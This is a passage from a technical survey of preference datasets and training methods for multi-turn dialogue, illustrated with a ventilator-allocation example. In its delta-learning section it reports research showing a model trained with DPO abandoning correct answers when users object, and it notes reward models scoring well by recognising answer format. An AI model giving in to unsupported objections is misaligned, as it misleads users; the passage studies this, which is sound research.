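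NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use the same unit. The second, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues), takes users' messages mostly from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. About 29 per cent of the prompts have several turns. Annotators score two responses to the last message on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. Under the guidelines, they evaluate only the final turn, even if the beginning of the conversation is nonsensical.

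The team discarded ChatGPT's original answers for licensing reasons and needed new ones for the middle of each conversation. The user's later messages already existed, so each new answer had to fit what came next. The team trained a reward model on conversation trees from Open Assistant, a collection in which one message can have several replies. They trained it to prefer the reply after which the conversation continued over another reply to the same message. The reward model therefore scored an early answer partly by how well it suited the later turns, which comes closer to judging coordination than the labelling does. Together with two other models, it ranked 16 candidates for each missing answer. But the team used it only to produce plausible histories. Some histories still contained contradictions, which the team did not consider a major problem because annotators could still judge the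 last answer.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 samples with an average of 3.5 turns of context. Here too, annotators compare two answers for the final turn. They mark one as slightly better, better or much better than the other and justify the choice in a sentence or two.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs from users' reactions. GPT-4 searched 148,715 multi-turn conversations between real users and ChatGPT for messages that expressed satisfaction ("thank you") or dissatisfaction ("revise it"). About 13 per cent of the conversations contained such a message, and complaints were much more common than thanks. In the main version of the dataset, the answer that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one, and GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted and writes a preferred answer to match. This produced 20,281 pairs.

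Each WildFeedback pair compares two responses at the final turn of a dialogue, although the evidence for its label comes from the user's next message. If a user complains that the charity answer contradicts the ventilator answer, a model can learn something about coordinating its answers from the resulting pair, but if the user complains only because they dislike lotteries, the same procedure produces a pair that rewards agreeing with them.

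### Votes on whole conversations

The best-known votes on whole conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user writes to two anonymous models at once and votes for the better one. In 2023 the group behind it released 33,000 records, each containing both models' full conversations and the user's vote (LMSYS, 2023). Each model continues from its own earlier answers, so the two sides can differ at every turn. A record with more than one turn therefore compares whole dialogues. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a paper on choosing which model should answer each turn, also describes the votes as conversation-level preferences.

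Most Arena conversations are short, however. The same project, by then called LMArena (2025), released another 140,000 conversations collected from April to July 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* classifies only about 18 per cent of recent prompts as multi-turn. When a user votes on a single exchange, they judge answers to an isolated question. Users also choose their own topics, so even a long conversation may contain no two questions whose answers could conflict.

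Other datasets collect preference labels at every turn. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two of these, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose users were recruited from many cultures. PRISM's users sometimes also write feedback on the whole conversation, but they don't compare it with another one.

Crowdworkers for *InterMT* rate single turns on four dimensions and then the entire conversation on five more, including awareness of context and consistency of style. None of the five specifically covers whether the model's claims agree with one another. The researchers found that modelling turn-level preferences captured people's values better than modelling whole-conversation preferences directly. This is some evidence against whole-dialogue labels, though it comes from conversations that mix text with images.

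*EthicMind* (2026), a paper on emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogue, had annotators compare whole dialogues. They saw two anonymous dialogues in random order and chose the one they preferred overall, or a tie, and the majority decided. They based their choice mainly on emotional quality and ethical appropriateness. The researchers used these votes to evaluate finished systems, not to train them.

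### Olmo 3 and the stronger model's answer

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a recent preference mixture in detail. The chat model's preference data use 259,922 prompts, of which only 10,000, just under 4 per cent, belong to the multi-turn part.

Half of those 10,000 come from self-talk, in which a language model extends an original prompt into a conversation by writing the user's follow-up requests. The other half come from synthetic context, in which a model writes either related but independent questions or paraphrases of the original prompt. These are placed before the original prompt, with answers, as earlier turns. For example, if the original prompt is "What principle should govern scarce resources?", the ventilator and charity questions could come before it.

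The two sides of each pair still share everything up to the last answer. The Olmo team did this to avoid ambiguity about which side is better. If earlier answers could differ too, one dialogue might have the better second answer and the other the better third, and a judge would have to decide how much each turn matters.

A stronger model writes the preferred last answer and a weaker one writes the rejected answer, so nobody judges these answers individually either. The team paired GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, or Qwen3 32B (32 billion parameters) with Qwen3 0.6B (0.6 billion). *TurnWise* (2026) later added more multi-turn pairs of this kind to the mixture.

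Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when it could write a better answer than either. In one experiment, they treated the number of bold headings in an answer as its quality. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average before training. Imitating answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but training with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81.1. When both answers had three headings, the average hardly changed. The model had learned to add headings, and it wrote far more than the examples contained. Training on pairs that rank a more consistent dialogue above a less consistent one might overshoot in a similar way and produce a model that never revises anything.

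Delta learning is also cheap. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model over answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model built from the same starting point, whose preference data cost about $10,000 to label with GPT-4o.

Under this rule, the larger model's answer counts as better even when it doesn't fit the earlier answers. For example, if the history contains "draw lots" and "fund each disease equally", the larger model's answer is still preferred if it is "save as many lives as possible". A model trained on this data therefore learns to coordinate its answers only to the extent that larger models fit their answers to the history more often than smaller ones do.

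The rule also rewards any other habit that distinguishes the two models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strongly. Suppose the model that writes the preferred answers shows some feature, such as bullet points, with probability *p<sub>c</sub>*, and the model that writes the rejected answers shows it with probability *p<sub>r</sub>*. If the two write independently, someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label correctly with probability

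$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 70 per cent of its answers and the other in 20 per cent, the guess is right 75 per cent of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't help, since every new pair has the same bias. When Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on data from many models with an external judge, its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 percentage points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The Olmo 3 team had more success with delta learning, and it isn't clear why the results differ. But both groups found that more variety helped. The Olmo 3 team's average benchmark score rose from 57.6 with delta learning alone to 60.4 when they added pairs GPT-4.1 had judged.

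Delta learning can teach a model to abandon correct answers when the user objects, which matters for dialogue. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did this 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent after it. The researchers found no record in the preference data that showed this behaviour, and only 11 in which a user corrected a fact at all. The likely source is the pair of models behind the delta-learning data. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When the researchers swapped the labels on the delta-learning pairs, the trained model gave in only 0.6 per cent of the time. A developer who used delta learning to build dialogues about scarce resources could therefore make the model more likely to give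 in when a user objects, even if every record looked harmless.

### MUSIC

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, start from the complaint that existing pairs differ almost entirely in the last turn. Their method, whose name stands for Multi-Step Instruction Contrast, creates pairs that differ over several turns:

1. Take a dialogue from an existing preference dataset and keep a random number of its opening turns. Two copies of this seed become the start of the preferred and the rejected dialogue.
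2. Have a language model play the user. It reads each dialogue separately and writes the next message.
3. In the preferred dialogue, have a model playing the assistant answer that message normally.
4. In the rejected dialogue, tell the assistant model to invent a related instruction with a different meaning and to write a good answer to that instead. Keep the answer but delete the invented instruction, so that the answer appears as a reply to the user's real message.
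5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to five turns, then train a reward model on the new pairs together with the original ones.

For the ventilator question, the invented instruction might be "Explain how hospitals decide how many ventilators to buy". The rejected dialogue would then contain a competent explanation of purchasing, even though the user had asked who should get the last machine. Because the simulated user reads that answer before writing the next message, the user's later questions can also differ between the two dialogues.

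Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Skywork, a preference dataset of mostly single-turn pairs. After removing very long conversations, they had about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 new ones. They then trained two reward models from Gemma 2 9B, one on the original pairs alone and one on both sets.

The main test was best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. At each of three turns, Gemma 2 9B wrote two, four or eight candidates, and the conversation continued from the highest-scoring one. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared pairs of finished conversations, with each pair shown in both orders. It consistently chose the ones guided by the MUSIC reward model, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates.

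Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the user's messages and both kinds of answer in the new pairs, and it played the user in the test. The MUSIC reward model may therefore have learned Gemini's preferences as well as what makes a good conversation. The experiment had no control with 31,000 extra final-turn pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from spreading the differences over several turns rather than from adding data.

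The team also used RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. It consists mostly of single-turn questions.

| RewardBench category | Original pairs only | With MUSIC pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| Chat | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| Chat Hard | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| Safety | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Reasoning | 78.6 | 82.5 |

MUSIC raised the Reasoning score by 3.9 points, although it adds ordinary conversations rather than reasoning problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that coherent dialogues may help a reward model assess steps of reasoning. But the score measures how well a reward model ranks other models' answers to mathematics and coding problems, and is only weak evidence of whether a model trained on those rankings would reason better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that in some of RewardBench's mathematics problems, the preferred answers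 use a different format from the rejected ones, so a reward model can score well by recognising the format.

MUSIC's pairs compare whole dialogues, but they don't isolate coordination, because the rejected answers are bad even when read alone. A judge who saw only the ventilator question and the explanation of purchasing given in reply would mark that answer down. The rejected dialogues may contain contradictions, but the contrast instruction doesn't require them. A reward model could therefore do well on these pairs without learning to compare a dialogue's answers with one another.

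### A record for the scarcity questions

A dataset meant to teach coordination should have rejected dialogues whose answers are good individually but don't fit together. One way to make such dialogues is to write two coordinated ones and swap their charity answers. The invented records below show the result.

| Part of the record | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred dialogue | Lots; equal funding; "treat competing claims equally" | Likelier survivor; most lives; "save as many lives as possible" |
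| Rejected dialogue | Lots; most lives; "treat competing claims equally" | Likelier survivor; equal funding; "save as many lives as possible" |
| Quality of each answer alone | Equal on both sides | Equal on both sides |
| Conflict | The charity answer contradicts the stated principle, with no explanation | The charity answer contradicts the stated principle, with no explanation |

In Record A, the charity answer is "equal funding" in the preferred dialogue and "most lives" in the rejected one. Record B reverses them. A reward model that scores each answer separately and adds the scores can't fit both records, so the model has to take account of the other answers. Someone who looked only at the charity answer would guess the label correctly half the time, which is what Curci and colleagues want for any feature the model should not learn to favour.

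Each answer has to make sense in both dialogues. If the charity answer began "For the same reason as with the ventilator", moving it to the other dialogue would create an obvious mistake, and the reward model could learn to spot that instead. The two original dialogues should also be similar in length and style.

These records might still train a model only weakly. The Olmo 3 team found that replacing the models behind their older preference data with better ones did not improve performance, probably because both answers in a pair were now good. Performance improved when they included weaker models and used the worst response as the rejected one. Records A and B avoid differences in the quality of individual answers, so the model has to learn from the contradiction alone. Nobody seems to have tested whether that contrast is large enough.

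### Justified distinctions and changes of mind

Swapping answers automatically can also produce a wrong label. If the charity answer in Record A's rejected dialogue explained that money can be divided between patients but a ventilator can't, the dialogue might be reasonable, so a labeller has to read the reasons. HelpSteer2's guidelines include a box to tick if a response contains contradictions, but no category for an apparent contradiction that the model has explained. A labeller of whole dialogues could use the following scheme.

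| What happens after the model recommends lots for the ventilator | Label |
|---|---|
| It recommends saving the most lives with the charity's money and gives no reason for the difference | Unexplained conflict |
| It does the same but adds only that "every situation is different" | Unexplained conflict |
| It explains that the money can be divided, and includes this in its stated principle | Coordinated |
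| It says that the charity question has exposed a flaw in its first answer, names the flaw and withdraws that answer | Justified revision |
| It withdraws the first answer after the user says only "That's wrong" | Unsupported revision |

The labeller should not supply a reason that the model left out, since a clever labeller can reconcile almost any two answers. A stated reason should also apply beyond the case that prompted it. If a model draws lots for the ventilator because it can't be divided, it should also draw lots for a kidney, which can't be divided either, or explain why not. Adding the kidney question to the dialogue would test whether the model applies its reason consistently.

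A dialogue with a justified revision should rank above one that leaves a conflict unexplained. It should also rank above one that defends a bad first answer to the end, since otherwise the model learns to defend its mistakes. But it should normally rank below a dialogue whose first answer was good, because if revision itself earned a bonus, a model could get it by making a mistake early and then correcting it. Blank and colleagues measured unsupported revisions, and a labeller who rewarded every graceful apology would encourage them.

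Comparing whole dialogues can penalise the original error as well as reward admitting it, provided the dataset includes some dialogues in which the first answer was right.

### Cost and agreement

Whole-dialogue labels require a lot of reading. To compare two dialogues of three answers each, a labeller reads six answers and gives one label, whereas reading six answers under Anthropic's method produces three. With ten questions per dialogue, the labeller reads twenty answers for one label, or about 34,000 characters at the average length in HelpSteer3. Checking every pair of answers in a dialogue for conflicts would take three checks for three answers and 45 for ten.

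Quality control multiplies this cost. HelpSteer2 used at least three annotators for each response, and two more when they disagreed strongly. The team and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations. Li, Zhang and colleagues call human labelling of long conversation pairs "prohibitively expensive", so they automated it.

To save money, *MultiTurnRoute* cuts each earlier message to 1,000 characters before a model judges the next answer, which can remove context the judge needs. The average HelpSteer3 response has about 1,700 characters, so a distinction explained near the end of an answer that long would be cut, and the judge might see a contradiction that isn't there.

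Even on single turns, people often disagree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. In HelpSteer2, the final agreement score was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on coherence may have been lower partly because nearly every response was rated highly, which left little variation to agree about, and partly because annotators were unsure whether coherence included consistency with earlier turns until the team clarified this during the project.

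Model judges may not solve the problem. In *InterMT*, they agreed with people about 60 per cent of the time on single turns and noticeably less often on whole conversations. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

HelpSteer3 reached an agreement score of 0.89, but only after the team removed outlying annotations and dropped samples on which even the three closest annotators disagreed widely. The team reasoned that strong disagreement suggests a task is too subjective or that annotators missed something. Questions about ventilators could easily fail this filter because people have real disagreements about them.

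Labels for coordination might be less affected by disagreement between labellers, because two people who disagree about lotteries can still agree that a dialogue contradicts itself. Records A and B also help check whether labellers are judging how well the answers fit together. A labeller who simply favours saving the most lives will choose the wrong dialogue in Record A and the right one in Record B, while one who attends to the contradiction will get both right.

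## How is a model trained on a preference between two dialogues?

When a judge marks one of two dialogues as better, a training method has to turn that single mark into changes to individual answers. The usual approach treats a dialogue as a sequence of decisions. At each turn, the model chooses an answer based on the history, which is everything said so far, including the user's latest message. The answer and the user's reply are added to the history, and the model chooses again. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Turn* that the quality of an answer then includes its effect on later turns.

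Deciding which answers were responsible for the result is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers on the problem. The simplest methods give every part of a dialogue the same credit, so a mistake at the third turn is penalized no more than each correct step after it. This is a serious problem for an AI agent that browses the web or writes code over 100 turns. It also arises in a dialogue with only three answers, such as one about ventilators, charities and principles.

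### DPO for whole dialogues

DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, extends to dialogues by adding up its log-probability ratios over the model's turns. Write *h<sub>t</sub>* for the history at turn *t* and *y<sub>t</sub>* for the model's answer, with *w* for the preferred dialogue and *l* for the rejected one. The loss for one pair of dialogues is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^w\mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^w\mid h_t^w)}-\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^l\mid h_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^l\mid h_t^l)}\right).$$

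The user's messages appear in the histories but have no terms of their own. The probability of a whole dialogue is the product of the probabilities of the model's answers and the user's messages. Training changes only the model, so the probabilities of the user's messages are the same in the numerator and the denominator and cancel. If a developer included terms for the user's messages by mistake, the model would also learn to write the messages of users in preferred dialogues.

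*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives this loss for models that solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. Training with the paper's multi-turn methods raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 51.0 to 54.5 per cent.

### One update on the scarcity questions

The judge scored the four dialogues that recommend drawing lots for the ventilator. When the reason was "one ventilator can't be divided", the judge gave a 9 if the charity answer was "most lives" and a 7 if it was "equal funding". When the reason was "numbers should never count", the judge gave a 3 for "most lives" and a 6 for "equal funding".

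This example starts with a model that is equally likely to pick either option at each point, and it omits the third question to keep the arithmetic short. A final-turn comparison could use the history containing "numbers should never count" and mark "equal funding" (6) as better than "most lives" (3). A whole-dialogue comparison could mark the dialogue that scored 9 as better than the one that scored 6. The table shows the probabilities after one update, with a step size chosen to make the numbers easy to see.

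| Answer | Before | After the final-turn comparison | After the whole-dialogue comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lots, because "one ventilator can't be divided" | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Lots, because "numbers should never count" | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| "Most lives", after "one ventilator can't be divided" | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| "Equal funding", after "numbers should never count" | 50% | 60% | 45% |

The final-turn comparison changes only the last answer. The whole-dialogue comparison also changes the ventilator answer, and moves it further than the charity answers. Both dialogues begin with the same question, so the preferred reason pulls that choice one way while the rejected reason pushes it the same way. The charity answers have different histories, and each gets only one push. (In a real network, the answers share parameters, so an update to one would affect the others too.)

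The last row shows the credit problem. "Equal funding" is the better answer once the model has said that numbers should never count, but the whole-dialogue comparison makes it less likely because it belongs to the losing dialogue. Training on both comparisons would raise its probability to about 55 per cent and leave the ventilator answers at 60 and 40. It is therefore useful to collect both kinds of data, because whole-dialogue comparisons can discourage a bad first answer and final-turn comparisons show how best to continue from it.

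### When users vary and dialogues diverge

The loss has a further problem if the user's replies are partly random. Let *V(h)* be the best result the model can expect from history *h*, after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Xiong and colleagues show that for the best possible policy π*, the judge's score *u* for a dialogue satisfies

$$u=\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)}+V(h_1)+\sum_{t\geq 2}\Big(V(h_t)-\mathbb{E}\big[V(h_t)\big]\Big),$$

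where each expectation is over the replies the user might have given to the previous answer. *V(h<sub>1</sub>)* cancels when both dialogues start with the same question. The last sum measures luck, or how much better or worse the user's actual replies were for the model than its average prospects. The DPO loss leaves this sum out and so treats luck as if the model had earned it.

For instance, the model might give the same ventilator answer to two users, and one thanks it while the other argues angrily. If the judge prefers the pleasant dialogue, training makes the model's reply to the friendly user more likely and its reply to the angry user less likely, even if both were the best replies available. Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem because running the same code always gives the same output. They warn that with a human or another language model as the user, the loss is biased and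 will not lead to the best policy.

The luck term is also zero for the scarcity questions if the developer writes all three in advance, because the next question then doesn't depend on the model's answer or on chance. However, a scripted user can't notice a contradiction and ask about it.

Dialogues that diverge from the first turn cause other difficulties, and Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, list three for methods that compare whole sessions. Harmless turns in a losing dialogue are treated as bad, as "equal funding" was above. The other speaker's behaviour may explain why a dialogue won. And if the dialogues have different numbers of turns, a normalising constant in some versions of the loss no longer cancels, because it appears more often on one side than the other. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, had dealt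 with length by normalising each side, in a loss that also gives earlier turns more weight. Ma and colleagues object that this normalisation lacks a rigorous proof.

One method trains the model on short stretches of two dialogues. GPT-4o finds the turn where a poor dialogue went wrong, and the model replays the dialogue from that point five times. If the best replay beats the original, it becomes the preferred dialogue. GPT-4o then picks out the part of the replay that made it better, and the loss compares that part with an equally long part of the original.

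SDPO was tested on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social tasks such as negotiations, scored from 0 to 10 on how well the character reached its goal. When Llama 3.1 8B talked to a copy of itself, it scored 7.81 after imitation training, 7.95 after DPO on single turns, 8.28 and 8.29 after two whole-session methods, and 8.56 after SDPO. Comparing more than one turn helped, and so did leaving out turns that didn't matter. These scores come from a single test run.

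### Multi-turn Preference Optimization

Lang and colleagues drop the assumption that every dialogue has a score. A judge might prefer dialogue A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can represent that. Their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), uses a preference model that takes two finished dialogues and estimates how likely a judge is to prefer each one.

Without scores to maximize, the goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy whose conversations would be preferred to any other policy's at least half the time. MTPO approaches this through self-play. The current model produces two conversations from the same starting point, the preference model compares them, and the current model is trained on the result.

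At each update, the method estimates a value *Q(h, y)* for giving answer *y* after history *h*. This is the probability that the finished conversation would beat one the current model produces from the beginning, minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy μ. The new policy is then

$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid h)\;\propto\;\mu(y\mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_k(y\mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q(h,y)}.$$

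This is a mirror-descent update, which improves a policy by multiplying its probabilities instead of adding to them. The first two factors keep the new policy close to the reference and to the current policy, and the third favours answers that lead to winning conversations. The settings η and α control the step size and the pull toward the reference.

In the scarcity example, suppose the judge always prefers the dialogue with the higher score and the model produces all four dialogues equally often. With ties counted as half, a dialogue that opens with "one ventilator can't be divided" beats one drawn at random from the model 75 per cent of the time, while one that opens with "numbers should never count" does so 25 per cent of the time. With η = 1 and no penalty, training multiplies the odds of the ventilator opening by e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65, which raises its probability from 50 to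 62 per cent. Training credits the opening answer for what usually follows it, even though the judge compared only finished dialogues.

Lang and colleagues proved that the method converges to the equilibrium when the policy is a table with a separate entry for every history. For language models, they used an approximation in which a second network estimates the value of each turn.

The test task was tutoring. A teacher model had to teach a student model a topic such as the periodic table, without knowing whether the student preferred, say, discussion or hands-on activities. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations and supplied the preferences, using instructions that favoured clear explanation and active participation. One baseline only imitated the original conversations. Another used labels for pairs of single answers, with the judge asked to consider their effect on the whole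 conversation. A third continued the conversation from each of the two answers and then compared the endings. The fourth learned a score from comparisons of whole conversations and trained on that score. The table shows how often each whole-conversation method won, with a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, as judge. MTPO-τ is a variant in which the model plays against a mixture of itself and the reference policy.

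| Method | Against imitation | Against single-answer labels | Against labels from continued answers | Against a learned whole-conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned whole-conversation score | 79% | 60% | 59% | – |
| MTPO | 91% | 61% | 60% | 57% |
| MTPO-τ | 91% | 65% | 63% | 59% |

The fourth column is the most relevant to the case for whole-dialogue comparisons, because that baseline also took the rest of the conversation into account but still lost about 60 per cent of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that its estimates went out of date as the policy changed, and that it compared only answers with the same history, not different routes through a conversation. With Gemini Ultra as judge and a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the advantages were larger, and MTPO-τ beat the learned score 86 per cent of the time. But the models were trained to satisfy Gemini's preferences, they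 were small even for 2024, and teaching well is not the same as giving coordinated answers.

### Regression on relative future reward

REFUEL, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future*, keeps the score and needs no second network to estimate values. It starts from a conversation that the current model has held with a simulated user, and picks a turn at random. From that turn, the model gives two different answers, *y* and *y′*, and finishes the conversation twice. A reward model scores the two finished conversations, *R* and *R′*. Training then minimises

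$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid h)}{\pi_k(y\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid h)}{\pi_k(y'\mid h)}\right]-\big(R-R'\big)\right)^2.$$

The new policy should favour *y* over *y′* by an amount that matches the difference in the final scores. Chance may strongly affect a single difference, but on average it equals the difference in value between the two answers.

For the two reasons for drawing lots, the possible differences are 9 − 3, 9 − 6, 7 − 3 and 7 − 6, which average 3.5. With η = 0.2, the odds of "one ventilator can't be divided" should rise by a factor of e<sup>0.7</sup>, or about two. Only the answer at which the conversations diverged gets the credit. The method compares "equal funding" with "most lives" separately, after the same history, so "equal funding" isn't penalized for following a bad reason.

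Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with those of the original at each of five turns. REBEL, in the table, is an earlier regression method that REFUEL extends.

| Method | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on last turns, existing conversations | 51.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
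| DPO on last turns, model's own conversations | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL on last turns, model's own conversations | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 70.4 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

By the fifth turn, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 70-billion-parameter one. But the largest gain in the table came from switching DPO to conversations the model had produced itself. REFUEL's lead over REBEL at turn 5 was under one point, which is less than the sampling error of about two points for 500 test conversations. Training on conversation histories like those the model will be given seems to explain much of the improvement, and more of it than crediting answers for their effect on later turns.

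The results were clearer in a second experiment that fixed the user's questions in advance, as in the scarcity example. On one dataset, REFUEL won 79.6 per cent of comparisons and the best baseline won 73.4 per cent. On another, the figures were 82.8 and 80.2 per cent.

### What has replaced these methods since 2025

Many recent systems hold a group of complete conversations with a simulated user, score each one, and reinforce those that score above the group's average. They usually use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which was first used for mathematics problems. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains the user simulator first, then freezes it and applies GRPO. As in dialogue-level DPO, the user's words stay in the history but do not count toward the loss.

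GRPO subtracts the group's average from each dialogue's score and divides by the standard deviation. The four scarcity dialogues, with scores of 9, 7, 3 and 6, would get about +1.27, +0.35, −1.50 and −0.12. Every answer in a dialogue receives that dialogue's number. After "numbers should never count", "equal funding" is slightly punished, but it gains relative to "most lives", which is punished far more. Both dialogues containing "one ventilator can't be divided" get positive numbers. With enough sampled dialogues, the shared number separates good answers from bad ones at every turn. Long conversations have too many combinations of answers for a small group to cover, so the signal becomes noisy.

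Researchers have responded by giving each turn its own credit. *EIBench* (2026) trains models to manage a simulated user's emotions, and rewards each turn based on how the user's state changes after the reply. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) lets rewards differ between turns while keeping each dialogue's average credit the same. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) optimises whole turns instead of single tokens, and *VETTA* (2026) estimates credit for turns and tokens separately.

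Turn-level credit is hard to assign for a contradiction, because a contradiction is a relation between two answers, each of which may be fine alone. Zhang defines an answer's credit by replacing it with another, continuing the dialogue in the same way, and comparing the results. By this test, if a model chooses evenly on the charity question, "lots" and "likelier survivor" are equally good first answers, and the charity answer gets all the blame for a mismatch. But if the model nearly always says "most lives" about the charity, "lots" usually leads to a contradiction and gets the blame. The model would then learn to favour the likelier survivor because of how it usually answers a later question.

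Interactive training also depends on the simulated user. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the harm from training on fixed histories. If a trained policy deviates by ε at every turn, the limit is proportional to 6ε for three turns and 55ε for ten, growing roughly with the square of the length. The harm from a simulated user that differs from real ones has a limit of the same form. They found that simulators based only on a prompt often accepted wrong answers, which rewards a model for giving them. To correct this, they fine-tune the simulator on messages from real people. In a dialogue about scarce resources, a simulated user that never noticed contradictions would give a model no practice at resolving them.

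DPO on whole dialogues is still in use. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies it to models that reason with tools, but acknowledges that it gives only coarse supervision. *When and What to Teach* (2026) trims the pairs, then averages the log-probabilities over turns so that a longer dialogue doesn't count for more.

### Comparing answers to different questions

The methods so far compare dialogues that begin in the same way. Joint preference optimisation, or JPO, drops this requirement. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked judges to compare an answer to one instruction with an answer to another and choose the one that served its own instruction better. A correct list of fruits, for example, beats "wear sunscreen, don't litter" as a list of beach activities. With *I* for an instruction and *R* for a response, the loss is

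$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(R_w,I_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(R_w,I_w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(R_l,I_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(R_l,I_l)}\right).$$

When both instructions are the same, this reduces to DPO. When they differ, the loss also includes the model's probability for each instruction.

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on labels from GPT-3.5. JPO's win rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's on summaries of Reddit posts and 3.3 points higher on open-ended dialogue. People could compare answers to different instructions, though they agreed somewhat less often than when both answers had the same instruction. Agreement was 62 per cent instead of 69 for summaries, and 68.8 per cent instead of 70.1 for dialogue.

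JPO doesn't teach coordination, because the two answers compete with each other. A judge might decide that "lots" answers the ventilator question better than "most lives" answers the charity question, but we can't tell from that whether one model should give both answers. To teach coordination, each side of the comparison would have to be a set of answers.

Even then, a DPO-style loss would fail if the answers came from separate conversations. It implicitly scores a set by adding one term per answer, and as shown earlier, such a sum can't represent a preference for "either principle, as long as the answers match". In a single dialogue, the term for the charity answer depends on the ventilator answer, so this limit doesn't apply.

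Set reinforcement learning gives one reward to a group of outputs. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a model to try different ways of solving a problem. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm forms smaller sets from them. Each set's score is the average correctness of its answers multiplied by the diversity of their strategies. An answer's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. A wrong answer can earn positive credit if it adds a new approach. On mathematics tests, this method raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in several attempts by up to 20 per cent.

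A group reward doesn't have to connect the answers in this way. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several possible diagnoses in one output and reward it for how many are correct. Apart from a rule against repetition, the amount each diagnosis adds to the reward doesn't depend on the others.

Orney and colleagues group answers to the same prompt, so any selection of them makes a valid set. For related prompts, each set would need one answer to each question. Four answers to each of the three scarcity questions would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sets. The algorithm would also have to compare each answer's credit with that of other answers to the same question, and a consistency score would replace the diversity score.

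Suppose a model answers the ventilator and charity questions twice each, in separate conversations. It answers "lots" and "likelier survivor" to the ventilator question, and "most lives" both times to the charity question. Two of the four pairs of ventilator and charity answers match, so the average score is 0.5. "Likelier survivor" matches in both of its pairs and gets +0.5, "lots" matches in neither and gets −0.5, and each charity answer matches in one and gets 0. If both charity answers had been "equal funding", "lots" would have gained instead. Set rewards can therefore coordinate answers that the model can't see together, which DPO on pairs of sets could not do. But like the filter described earlier, they reinforce the model's stronger habit.

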